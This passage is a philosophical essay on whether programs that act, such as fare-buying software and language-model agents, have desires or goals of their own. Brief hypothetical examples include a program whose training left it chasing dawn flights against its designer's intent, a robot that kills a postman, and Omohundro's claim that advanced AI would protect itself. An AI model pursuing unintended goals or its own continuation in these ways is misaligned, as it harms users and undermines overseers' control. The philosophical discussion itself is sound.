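While the original chances hold and the learner keeps waiting, all three programs do equally well on average, so we can't tell from their scores which of them, if any, wants a cheap ticket. We learn more when the chances change, because the planner and the learner then act differently, in a way that keeps the price down, while the rule keeps waiting and Ana pays more. Whether this means they differ in their desires depends on what desires are.

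### Five theories of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from the many effects that a desire usually has. If Nora wants tea, she will tend to make herself a cup, like the thought of tea, dislike being without it and think it seems a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, makes her state a desire. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) finds three main answers among those who approach the question scientifically: action, pleasure and reward-based learning. Two other answers are that to desire something is to judge it good, and that to have a desire is to behave in a way others can best make sense of by attributing one.

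The table gives the verdict of each theory on whether the three programs desire a cheap ticket.

| What a desire is | Rule | Planner | Learner | Does it require consciousness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to do what one believes will bring something about | No | Yes, if its list of chances is a belief | Yes, if its average is a belief | No |
| A judgement that something is good, or its appearing good | No | Only if ranking prices is judging them | Only if ranking prices is judging them | Perhaps, if it must *appear* good |
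| A disposition to feel pleasure at having something and displeasure at lacking it | Not unless it can feel | Not unless it can feel | Not unless it can feel | Yes |
| The use of a representation of something to drive reward-based learning | No | No | Yes, in a very simple form | No |
| A state that we need to attribute in order to make sense of behaviour | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based theory of desire the most widely held. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because it implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. The usual repair adds beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's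 beliefs were true. The planner fits this definition well. Given false chances, it may overpay, but its actions would have saved money on average if those chances had been right. The learner fits in the same way, with its average in place of the planner's list. The rule doesn't fit, because it has no beliefs about fares to guide its behaviour, and at most it desires to wait.

Longin's point still gives a reason to doubt that a list of chances is a belief, since the list's meaning may come entirely from the programmer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that belief requires very little on theories like Stalnaker's, so even a simple reinforcement learner has beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals.

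Other critics think that even the repaired theory implies desires where there are none. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault. His nerves then dispose him to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. Warren Quinn imagines a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that one is off. Chris Heathwood responds to cases of compulsion by distinguishing two senses of wanting: being disposed to try to get something, and being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that only genuine attraction bears on how well a person's life goes.

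Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a machine might be genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition comes from reasoning towards its basic goals rather than from rote habit or interference. The planner might meet this condition, though the rule would not. But the condition is too weak. A man in Quinn's state could reason well about how to reach a radio in the next room and still find no appeal in turning it on. If wanting requires appeal, the planner's calculations are not evidence that it wants anything.

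### Goodness and pleasure

If to desire something is to believe it good, the rule again has no desire. The planner is harder to classify. It computes that waiting costs 275 and buying costs 300, and it picks the lower number. Nothing in the number 275 marks it as good or bad. If we changed one line so that the planner picked the higher number, the same calculation would make it buy the more expensive ticket. So any evaluation must lie in how the planner uses the numbers. A defender of the theory could accept this and say that ranking outcomes and choosing by the ranking is a crude way of judging one better. Or the defender could insist that desire requires a concept of goodness, in which case neither the planner nor the learner has desires.

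If desiring something requires representing it as good, animals pose a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats seem to want to escape cats but don't seem to represent anything as good. A theory that loosens the requirement for rats may have to loosen it for some machines. In a more technical objection, David Lewis argued that equating the strength of a rational person's motivation with her degree of belief that something is good leads to contradictions in standard decision theory, because the theory revises beliefs and desires by different rules. Several philosophers have answered with other formulations. Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the problem by treating a desire as something's *appearing* good. An appearance is not a belief, since a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight.

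Haas (2023) argues in *The Evaluative Mind* that evaluation requires less than this. On Haas's account, minds not only represent how things are but also compute which states of affairs are better or worse relative to some goal. Haas largely agrees with the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that classical computers "don't give a damn", but takes giving a damn to mean assessing how things are going relative to a goal, and thinks reinforcement learning shows how to build much of this into an artificial agent. If that is all it takes, the learner gives a damn about prices in a small way. Anyone who finds this absurd probably assumes that giving a damn involves feeling something.

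On the pleasure-based theory, to want a cheap ticket is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to you that you have one and displeasure when it seems that you don't. The three programs therefore want nothing unless they can feel, and nothing about comparing two numbers suggests that they can. The Weather Watchers, who long for sunshine but cannot act, come from Galen Strawson's defence of this theory. He also holds that a state can't be *about* anything without consciousness, which would mean that the planner lacks beliefs as well as desires.

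Some evidence against the theory comes from experiments. Tan's *Can machines have desires?*, an essay from Brown University, describes a 1991 study in which heroin addicts in hospital could earn an injection by pressing a lever three thousand times within forty-five minutes. They did this for a dose of morphine as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. In another 1991 experiment, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats seek out and eat food without the tongue and paw movements that usually show enjoyment.

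These results suggest that wanting and enjoying can occur separately. They don't show that something that never enjoys anything could want, because the addicts and the rats could feel pleasure at other times. A philosopher who thinks desire requires a general capacity for feeling could therefore accept both findings. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes affective desires from goal states, which he says many philosophers confuse with them. On this distinction, a machine could have goal states without affective desires, though Carruthers also thinks that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decisions.

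The pleasure theory also has to explain pleasure without using desire, but some philosophers think pleasure should be explained in terms of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that on Timothy Schroeder's account, pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are being satisfied. If so, desires have to exist before pleasure can represent their satisfaction.

### Learning and interpretation

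Schroeder's own theory is that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Nomy Arpaly, who has written with him on desire, also defends the theory. The main evidence for it comes from the brain, where dopamine-releasing cells become more active when an animal receives an unexpected treat. Schroeder argues that this system produces a learning signal and underlies the familiar effects of desire on action, feeling and attention. On his theory, actions and feelings are only what desires normally cause.

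The learner seems to qualify. When it pays a new fare, its average moves by a fraction of the difference between that fare and the old average. A fare of 450 after the first ten waits moves the average by (450 − 275) / 11, or about 16, which makes the learner a little less likely to wait again. Low fares make it more likely to repeat the choice that led to them. A program that averaged temperatures would do the same arithmetic, but there would be no reward, because the result wouldn't make the program more or less likely to do anything. Tan argues that a more elaborate program, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their value and sends the learning signal, can plausibly have desires without being conscious.

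It is odd that the planner has no desires on this theory because it doesn't learn, when it reacts at once to new information and saves Ana money the same day. The learner counts as having a desire even though it may go on wasting her money for several trips. The theory also implies that a creature could desire sunny days without being glad of them or ever doing anything about them, as long as they drove its learning. Schroeder could reply that we are discovering what desires are, as chemists discovered what water is, and should expect surprises. That reply is reasonable for animals, which share a reward system. It is less convincing for machines, because a science of desire based on animals doesn't settle whether a planner built on other principles has the same kind of state or a different one that does a similar job.

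On the interpretation theory, whether a system has desires depends on its pattern of behaviour. The planner counts as what Dennett called an "intentional system" in *Intentional Systems* (1971), since an observer could predict that it buys today by attributing to it a desire to save money and a belief in the new chances. But someone who reads its few lines of code can predict the same thing by comparing two numbers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that, besides predictive success, Dennett requires the explanation by beliefs and desires to be *better* than one that treats the system as a physical object or an artefact. It is doubtful that the planner or the learner meets this requirement, and the rule needs no such explanation because "it buys tomorrow" fully describes what it does.

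More complicated programs do better by this standard. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a language-model agent in a simulated town whose description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited all the residents and asked what they would like to do at the party. Without that aim, an observer would have little to connect those conversations. Similarly, when Ana's language-model agent retries a payment, changes seller and checks the dates again, its wish for a cheap ticket, or something very like a wish, connects steps that have little else in common.

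### Which theories require consciousness

Of the five theories, only the pleasure-based one makes consciousness essential to every desire, though the version on which a desired thing appears good may do so too, if "appearing" means a conscious experience. On Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, believing something consists partly of tendencies to have certain experiences and partly of tendencies to act and think in certain ways. A machine without experiences could therefore still be a borderline believer, and one could say the same about desire.

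Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that most theories of desire are right to leave consciousness out. They argue that if we met an advanced alien species, we could know what the aliens believed and wanted while still being unsure whether they were conscious. The example is persuasive evidence that we could learn about the aliens' beliefs and desires before learning whether they were conscious. It's weaker evidence that consciousness is unnecessary for desire, since we might be assuming that creatures who built spaceships had feelings of some kind.

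So the claim that the machine has no desires at all holds for the rule on all these theories, if we take the action theory in its repaired form. For the learner, it holds only on the pleasure-based theory, or if we set a strict standard for what counts as believing, judging or needing an interpretation. For the planner, it holds in those cases and also on the learning-based theory, because the planner doesn't learn. On the most widely held theory, both the planner and the learner desire a cheap ticket if their states count as beliefs. Someone who denies this because neither program would be disappointed by a fare of 450 is using the narrow sense of desire, and it is doubtful that acting requires desire in that sense.

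### Butlin on instrumental value

Butlin's account of what separates actors from other systems that learn doesn't mention feeling. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is an action when thought controls it. A bird that tries pecking at red pellets and finds them good to eat learns to peck at them selectively. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking, partly *because* of that correlation. Dretske concludes that the state now represents the pellets and that pecking at them is something the bird does.

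Butlin objects that this makes an actor of AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. Training involves showing it a picture, comparing its answer with the correct label and adjusting its connections to reduce the difference. This gives AlexNet an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas and makes it answer "panda", just as Dretske requires. But AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. Like a heart, it has a function but is not an actor.

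He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN received no information about which move was correct, only what happened next and whether the score changed. A move that earns no points may be necessary to reach a position where many can be won, so DQN had to learn to use the effects of its moves on what it would face later. AlexNet never had to do this, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

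Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, which means that information about how outputs lead to later inputs influences it, and that its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole period of interaction. Reinforcement learners usually meet both conditions and classifiers don't. He adds that agents in this sense are exactly the things that have goals. By a goal he means a standard of success for the whole system, not one that a person has in mind, and this standard comes from the way the system's outputs were shaped by their contribution to later reward.

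His account excludes two of the three ticket programs and leaves the third on the edge:

- The rule learned nothing, so it is not an agent.
- The planner looks ahead but didn't learn its list of chances. Butlin excludes planners whose programmer supplied the model, because they have little autonomy.
- The learner is a borderline case. If waiting is like pulling a lever that pays out a price, it faces what researchers call a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Butlin excludes programs that solve only such problems, because their choices don't change the situation they face next.

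Butlin would count the learner as an agent if the task changed slightly. Suppose that on the second day it sees the new fare and must choose again whether to buy or wait for a third day, so that waiting on the first day leads to a further choice. If the learner records the final price after each choice, averages the results and shifts towards the choices with better averages, it is using a method called Monte Carlo control. Butlin considers this enough for agency, even though such a program never represents which situation follows which. The planner would qualify too if it learned the chances from past fares and used them to look several days ahead.

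On this account, whether a system is an agent depends heavily on how it learned. One could train a second program to copy DQN by giving it the right move for each screen, as AlexNet was given the right label for each image. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, even if it plays identically, because its own learning was not sensitive to the consequences of its moves. He considers judging a system instead by the reasoning that produces its outputs at the time, but objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN reasons much before it responds, so this test would not easily distinguish them.

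That is a fair point about DQN, but it doesn't apply to the planner, which works out the consequences before it acts. If the question is whether the planner acts *now*, it is hard to justify excluding it because someone else entered the probabilities. A traveller who reads the probabilities in a newspaper and then decides to wait is certainly acting. She has also learned many other things, including how to read, and Butlin could say that this makes the difference.

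Language models in their basic form learn by predicting the next word of existing texts, and their predictions don't affect which words come next in training. Butlin therefore denied in 2022 that such models are agents, however fluent they are. He noted that developers sometimes train them further by reinforcement. His reason for excluding them no longer applies when this training consists of tasks with many steps, in which the model's output affects its later input.

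Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. In Davidson's terms, the model functions partly as a belief about what an action will lead to, and the ranking of outcomes functions partly as a pro-attitude. A planner that had learned the probabilities would wait *because* its model predicts a lower price later, whereas the learner without a model has only a record that waiting has gone well.

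*Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article in *Mind & Language*, treats a related ability as the essence of agency, that of making counterfactual models of what one's actions would lead to. By this standard the planner has a better claim to agency than DQN, which never works out what would happen if it moved differently. Whether the planner's claim is a good one depends on whether computing an outcome from a supplied list counts as making a model. Looking ahead matters in both accounts, but they differ about learning. Neither requires the system to feel anything about the outcome.

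### The thermostat

If a system has desires whenever attributing them to it predicts its behaviour, even a thermostat may want the room to be warm. An observer who supposes that it wants the room at 20 degrees will correctly predict when it switches the heating on. Many people take the implication that thermostats have desires as proof that the theory is flawed.

One answer is that appealing to desire adds nothing to the explanation in this case. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* develops this answer with what it calls a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. The explanation they share is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some. A thermostat fails the condition because one strip of metal that bends as it cools explains every closing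 of the switch. The planner fails it too, since one comparison of two numbers explains both why it waits and why it buys. A program that can look for a cheap ticket in dozens of ways is less likely to fail.

This answer need not make desire depend on how much the observer knows. *The intentional stance*, a course page from Lancaster University, presents Dennett's example of Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They might see no more reason to attribute beliefs to people than to a thermostat. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss real patterns in human behaviour, which are visible only to someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires. Similarly, even if an engineer could trace every calculation in Ana's language-model agent, that would not show that its behaviour had no pattern of wanting.

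Dretske answers that a thermostat hasn't learned anything, because its designers fixed the connection between temperature and switch. Dennett objects that it isn't clear why learning should matter when evolution or design could have produced the same connection. Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument but admits that it needs more justification. The requirement excludes ordinary thermostats, but one that learned by reinforcement to start heating at five in the morning, because this led to a warm kitchen at seven, would meet both of Butlin's conditions.

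One could also accept that thermostats have desires of a very thin kind. We could then infer almost nothing about a thing from its having such a desire. It wouldn't follow that switching off the heating frustrates anyone, or that a cold room matters to the thermostat. But if such desires count, the argument from desire has a false premise, because the machine does have desires. Someone who rules them out by requiring feeling is using the narrow sense of desire again.

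### Utility as description

Economists and decision theorists often speak of a chooser's utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who knows enough of a minimally rational person's preferences between pairs of options can work out how strong those preferences are. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a result of this kind in 1944. Such results start from a person's preferences, so they do not show that anything with a utility function must want what the function ranks highly.

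Suppose we give the planner's ticket at 200 a utility of 1 and a ticket at 450 a utility of 0. To find the utility of a ticket at 300, we offer the planner a choice between paying 300 for certain and a gamble between paying 200 and 450, and we vary the chances until neither option is better by its standard. This happens when the chance of paying 200 is 0.6, because 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 450 = 300, so a ticket at 300 has a utility of 0.6. The planner has never computed this number. Its code deals only in prices, and the 0.6 is part of our description of its choices. The scale is also arbitrary, since doubling every utility and adding 5 would give numbers that describe exactly the same choices, so there is no point in looking inside the planner for the "right" ones.

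A program could even make these choices without comparing anything. Somebody who had watched the planner could write a very long table that lists pairs of options and the answer for each. As long as Ana's pair of options was listed, the table would give the same answer as the planner, and the same utility function would describe it. On the view that a desire is an internal representation that causes action, the table has no desire for a cheap ticket, because it contains only answers.

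The rule shows that a utility function can fit behaviour without telling us much. Someone who saw the rule wait under both sets of chances might describe it as a bargain hunter, to whom a ticket at 200 is worth a large risk of paying 450. That description would fit if a ticket at 300 had a utility below 0.3. But the rule would also wait if tomorrow's fare were certain to be 450, and no function that ranks cheaper tickets above more expensive ones can describe that. A function that assigns a utility of 1 to waiting and 0 to buying today would fit everything the rule will ever do, but it wouldn't explain any of it.

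A utility function is more informative when it is simple and still fits a machine's choices in new situations. If desires are dispositions to act, such a fit is evidence of desire, because the function summarises those dispositions. The evidence is weaker if desire requires a particular kind of inner state or feeling, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

The same question arises about people. Haas contrasts neoclassical economics, which says that people choose *as if* they maximised an internal value function, with neuroeconomics, which holds that the brain really does assign values to options. Neuroeconomists ask people to choose between offers, infer from the choices how much they value each offer, and compare these values with brain signals. They have found, for example, that people value a larger payment less when it comes with a more demanding task, and that the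 brain represents this reduction in areas that handle value in general. A programmer can read the ticket programs' code to see whether they really assign values. The planner and the learner each store a figure for the cost of waiting and compare it with today's fare, and the rule does neither.

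## Whether goals given by a designer can be a machine's own

Even if a program wants a cheap ticket in some sense, one can deny that the want is its own. The designer chose low prices as the standard, or Ana typed them into her instruction, and the program merely carries out what they want. The argument from desire allows for this, because it says that whatever acts has desires *of its own* and that the machine has none. Those words can mean at least four things:

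- *Origin*: the desire did not come from someone else.
- *Function*: the desire works inside the system and guides what it does.
- *Endorsement*: the system approves of the desire on reflection, or could revise it.
- *Stake*: the system itself has something to lose if the desire goes unfulfilled.

Whichever meaning we choose has to make both premises true. If a meaning makes it obvious that machines have no desires of their own, it may also imply that many things that act have none.

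Four cases help distinguish these meanings. Lena works at a travel agency, and her boss tells her to find Ana the cheapest fare. Omar has a strong desire to collect stamps, but a surgeon secretly implanted it in him and he would like to be rid of it. A sheepdog herds because generations of breeders chose dogs that did. Finally, a designer who wanted cheap tickets trained a learning program by rewarding it for low prices, but the cheapest flight in training always left at dawn, and the program has come to pursue dawn flights. It will search several sites and wait for days to get one, even when a noon flight costs half as much.

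| Whose desire? | Origin | Function | Endorsement | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's, to find the cheapest fare | No, her boss assigned it | Yes | Yes, she could object or resign | Yes, she could lose her job |
| Omar's, to collect stamps | No, a surgeon implanted it | Yes | No | Yes, he suffers when he resists it |
| The sheepdog's, to herd | Partly: breeders strengthened an older drive | Yes | No | Yes, if it is miserable when it can't herd |
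| The program's, to book dawn flights | Doubtful: training produced it, but nobody intended it | Yes | No | Nothing obvious |

Lena, Omar and the dog all act on these desires, so an actor needn't have originated or endorsed the desire it acts on. This doesn't refute the premise that whatever acts has desires of its own, because all three also have other desires. Refuting it would require an example of something that acts but has no desires of its own.

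### Where the goal came from

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa regards any goals an autonomous system sets itself as sub-goals that serve the ones people built in. One of her examples is software that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. She argues that we can't make sense of this from the software's workings alone, and that we also have to know the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Animals are different, in her view, because we can explain their behavior by survival and reproduction.

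Popa still accepts that AI systems can perform actions and have a minimal kind of agency. She therefore supports the premise that machines have no goals of their own but rejects the premise that anything that acts must have goals of its own.

Popa's account fits the dawn-flight program less well. Only a preference for dawn flights explains why the program passed over the cheaper noon flight, and neither the designer nor Ana has that preference. The designer's wish for low prices doesn't explain the choice, though we need it to judge whether the program did its job. Popa could call the choice a design fault, which is how she treats a Mars rover that learns its own ways of exploring and then falls into a hole. This seems right about who should fix the program, and responsibility is her main concern, but it doesn't make the preference the designer's.

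Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a course page, draws a stronger conclusion from origin:

1. Whatever is an agent has original agency.
2. Anything that someone designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine has a designer and a programmer.
5. Therefore no machine is an agent.

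The page supports this with a story about Ted, a paranoid survivalist. Ted first rigs a gun with strings to fire when anyone opens his door. Later he builds a robot that compares faces with a list of friends, and adds to the list whenever it sees Ted greet someone. One day it kills a substitute postman. We would send Ted to a secure hospital and the robot to the scrap heap, and the page uses this difference as evidence that the robot's agency was only ever derived from Ted's. If a machine learns by reward and punishment, its agency derives from whoever rewards and punishes it.

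The story shows whom to blame, which is a different question from who acted. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts, but nobody thinks it deserves moral blame.

Dennett responds to arguments from origin by saying that human goals are derived too. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and hibernates inside a robot that must keep him safe until then. He can't foresee every danger, so the robot has to find energy, avoid threats and make plans by itself. Dennett argues that natural selection built us in much the same way, as survival machines for our genes, so anyone who says the robot's goals are really the sleeper's must accept that ours are borrowed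 too. We also take many goals from our parents and teachers.

The sceptic can answer that genes, unlike a designer, are not someone and have no desires to hand on. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should affect whether the recipient acts. Suppose a laboratory built a perfect copy of Ana, with all her memories and desires. The copy's desires would all come from someone else's specification, but she would surely be acting when she bought a ticket. So if "its own" means "not from someone else", something can act without having desires of its own.

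The origin of a desire does not determine the role it plays now. A man may start running because his doctor told him to, and still run twenty years after the doctor's death.

### Whether the goal works inside the machine

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), the computer scientist Stan Franklin and the psychologist Art Graesser require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". That agenda may consist of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals that another agent designed in, as in software. The system must sense its surroundings and act on them over time, in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program is not an agent, because it runs once and stops, and its output doesn't normally affect its later input. Ana's fare-sorting program is not an agent either, for the same reasons. Her language-model agent qualifies while it is running, and Franklin and Graesser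 accept that a thermostat does too.

The philosopher Charles Taylor also discusses a payroll computer, but he uses it to deny that machines have purposes of their own. He argues, in a passage quoted in Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024), that the machine is calculating the payroll only because we use it for that. If someone ran the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi. Taylor calls such a purpose derivative and says that people and animals have original purposes. Dai thinks the argument applies equally to today's far more capable systems, because purpose does not depend on capability.

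John Searle reaches a similar view by a more general argument. As Preston reconstructs it, computation consists of operations on symbols, but nothing in physics makes a state a symbol. A machine therefore computes only relative to an observer who treats its states as symbols. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* gives the example of a machine that receives 2 and 2 and outputs 4, where the output means nothing until a person interprets it. If a machine's goals are part of its computations, they too exist only relative to an observer. Searle thought it unrealistic to fear that computers would set out to destroy us, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations" (quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*).

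Searle's argument is persuasive about the payroll computer, whose output does nothing until somebody uses it, but less so about Ted's robot. However anyone interpreted its internal states, the robot would still turn towards an unfamiliar face, correct its aim if the face moved, and fire. Similarly, the dawn-flight program will keep looking for dawn flights however we describe it. The argument may still show that these machines don't understand what they are aiming at, which would matter if acting requires beliefs, as Davidson's account implies.

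Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, argues that a computer could in principle have reasons of its own, if internal states that are about things in the world caused its behaviour. Outside influences also shape people's reasons, and we still call those reasons theirs. Critics object that no such states turn up in the hardware. Powers replies that we don't find reasons among neurons either, because reasons belong to a different level of explanation. He adds that he can think of no evidence that could show that a computer's states mean nothing *to it*. This last step is weak, because a lack of evidence against a claim is not evidence for it. The sentences on a computer's screen might also make sense to us simply because people programmed it to produce them.

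Even if it doesn't require understanding, this meaning of "its own" excludes some machines. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that seems human in every way while a programmer determines its choices from moment to moment. The Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi page compares it to a remotely operated submarine and concludes that whatever the android does is the operator's doing. The goals that guide the android are in the operator's head. By contrast, the dawn-flight program would keep pursuing dawn flights even if everyone who had worked on it died.

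Anything that acts plausibly has desires of its own in this sense, since something inside it has to guide what it does. But then it is no longer obvious that the machine lacks them. On the theory that desires are dispositions to act on one's beliefs, the dawn-flight program has a desire of its own if its states count as beliefs.

### Endorsement and revision

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems only seem to be goal-directed, because they optimise outcomes that somebody specified in advance. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts its movements and internal processes in order to survive. But having a fixed objective can't be the difference, because a bacterium can't exchange survival for another goal any more than a chess program can decide to stop trying to win. Formosa and colleagues also say that language models are purely reactive and can't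 adapt to new circumstances. That description fits Ana's program poorly, because it changes its plan when a payment fails. The difference seems to be that the bacterium, unlike the program, is alive and can die.

For full autonomy, Formosa and colleagues also require that an agent set and rank its own goals, choose from a range of worthwhile options, and be able to reflect on its values and change them. They discuss Harry Frankfurt's 1971 proposal that autonomy involves wanting to have the desires one acts on. Critics reply that people can sincerely endorse values that an oppressive upbringing taught them. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people with such an upbringing, since training imposes "values" that the systems can't critically revise.

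The comparison is a good one, but people who grew up under oppression still act. A daughter who gives up university because her family taught her that women shouldn't study is acting intentionally. She may lack autonomy, but Formosa and colleagues treat autonomy as more than basic agency. Small children and sheepdogs also act, though they don't examine their values at all.

Dai sets a similarly high standard. She takes from Taylor the idea of strong evaluation, which means judging one's motives by the kind of person one wants to be. For example, someone might refuse to do something cowardly because she wants to be courageous. Dai calls this kind of agency volitional and denies that AI systems have it, because they have no intrinsic desire to be one kind of agent rather than another. A decision also leaves the system as it was, since producing an output doesn't change the model's internal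 settings.

She considers one possible exception, a training method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles to judge which behaviour is better. She says that even if this resembles strong evaluation, the purpose is still derived because people wrote the principles.

Dai's answer relies on where a goal came from, and the same objection would apply to people. Ana may revise her values by asking whether they are fair, but she learned to care about fairness from somebody. If she first had to approve that standard by another standard of her own, she could never begin. Taylor also says that animals have original purposes even though they don't evaluate themselves this way. So on his own account, strong evaluation distinguishes human agency but isn't necessary for acting.

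### The employee's further desires

Lena's case seems to answer the sceptic directly, because she is plainly acting when she pursues a goal her boss gave her. The sceptic can reply that Lena took on the task because she wants her wages or likes being good at her job. Those desires are hers, and they explain why she pursues a goal that someone else chose. The program has no comparable desires to explain why it pursues the goal it received.

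This is a fair answer, because Lena's case doesn't show that something with *only* given goals can act. But Ana's language-model agent has more than the goal she gives it. Training has already given it a tendency to follow instructions like hers, and perhaps to refuse others. This tendency explains why it takes on Ana's goal, much as Lena's wish for wages explains why she takes on her boss's. When Dai applies List and Pettit's conditions for agency to language models, she counts both the user's prompt and this kind of training as motivational states. The developers gave the agent this tendency, but we have already seen that origin doesn't settle whether something acts.

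Lena's explanations also come to an end. She wants her wages so that she can buy food, and hunger, as Nagel noted, simply comes over us. If hunger can move her without another desire behind it, the sceptic needs to explain why the program's basic tendency can't move the program in the same way. The best answer is that hunger matters to Lena because without food she will suffer and eventually die, whereas nothing happens to the program if it never finds a ticket.

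### Having something at stake

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, held that the main difference between people and computers is that nothing matters to computers. In *Robot says*, Boden (2018) recalls John Marcher, a Henry James character to whom nobody has ever really mattered. This sets him apart from other people, she writes, but not from AI systems, for which nothing matters. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, from which she adapted the essay, she argues that caring is based on needs. People have mostly the same needs but different goals, and they accept goals only in relation to their needs. If a computer needs nothing, it has no such basis for accepting one goal over another.

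Boden used this point against the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves. The blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes her objection that Omohundro assumes such systems can have goals "in the same (caring) sense that we do".

Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" comes from a 1979 essay on understanding language. He argued that understanding a story can depend on having a life and a sense of self that one cares about. Language models now answer questions about stories very well, so either they care or answering well doesn't require caring. The second seems far more likely. Nothing would matter to them even so, but we could no longer use their failures with stories as evidence of that.

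The blog post *Meh bots* (2018) agrees with Boden that no current computer has anything like human motivation, but says her lecture doesn't convincingly explain why computers could never have it. *Three rules for any article on AI* also asks how she can know that a future AI will have no needs.

The strength of these objections depends on what a need is. Needs may have to be felt. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes Boden as writing that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". If caring is a feeling, her claim is about desire in the narrow sense, and it is doubtful that acting requires desire of that kind. Alternatively, a need may be whatever a living thing must have to keep itself going, in which case a bacterium has something at stake even if it feels nothing. Aeon's *Can computers think?* draws a related idea from the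 philosopher of biology Hans Jonas, that a creature never disturbed by anything would have no goals, no tasks and no care.

A program might have needs of this second kind to some degree. Suppose a program pays for its computer time with commissions on ticket sales, and the hosting company deletes it if it runs out of money. It must then sell tickets to go on existing. Needing something to keep running isn't enough to give it a stake, since a car needs oil and we don't think the car has anything to lose. A bacterium is different because its own activity constantly rebuilds the body that carries out that activity. The program is somewhere between the two, because it earns the money that keeps it running but other people repair the machines it runs on. Having a stake seems to be a matter of degree that depends on how a thing works. If so, "can't care" is too strong, even if almost every program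 today has nothing to lose.

Of the four meanings, this one best supports the sceptic. The machine probably has no desires of its own in this sense, and there is no easy counterexample to the claim that anything that acts has such desires. Everything that uncontroversially acts is either alive or, like a company, made up of living people. But that may be only because there were no other candidates until recently.

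To defend the claim, the sceptic has to say what a stake contributes to action. One answer is that without a stake, nothing can count as failure *for the machine*. If the program misses a dawn flight, we may call that a failure, but the program is no worse off. One reply is that the program responds to a missed dawn flight by looking for another, so its own workings already distinguish success from failure. On this view, a thing can fail at what it is doing without being harmed, as Lena can fail to find a cheap fare for a customer she will never see again. The sceptic must then argue that Lena's failure counts as hers only because other things matter to her.

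### Building desires out of simpler ones

The conference abstract *Desire homuncularism* proposes an account of what real caring would require. Philosophers of mind have long tried to explain intelligence by dividing a mind into simpler parts, or homunculi ("little men"), each of which does a less intelligent job. The abstract applies this idea to desire, arguing that complex desires about the world must consist of simpler ones. It develops a suggestion from Dennett, who by 2017 had come to think that genuine minds need parts with their own simple forms of caring and agency.

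Dennett took the suggestion from Terrence Deacon, who looked for the origin of purpose in physical processes that keep one another going. In the simplest case, each of two processes would soon use itself up on its own, but they slow each other down, so both last longer. More elaborate purposes can develop in nature from such beginnings.

The abstract's first argument compares a company with a volunteer club. A stereotypical company keeps pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, but a club's goals change when a member joins or leaves, because they are a compromise among what its members want. The proposal is that a genuine mind's goals are like the club's, in that its parts make up the goals and don't merely serve them.

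The second argument is that such goals are harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a company's desire for profit by changing figures in a spreadsheet, but fooling the club would mean fooling every member about a different thing. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has a very detailed model of the game but only a thin goal of winning. The abstract suggests that language models may be similar. It leaves open the possibility that a machine could care, because something that isn't alive could have the right organisation.

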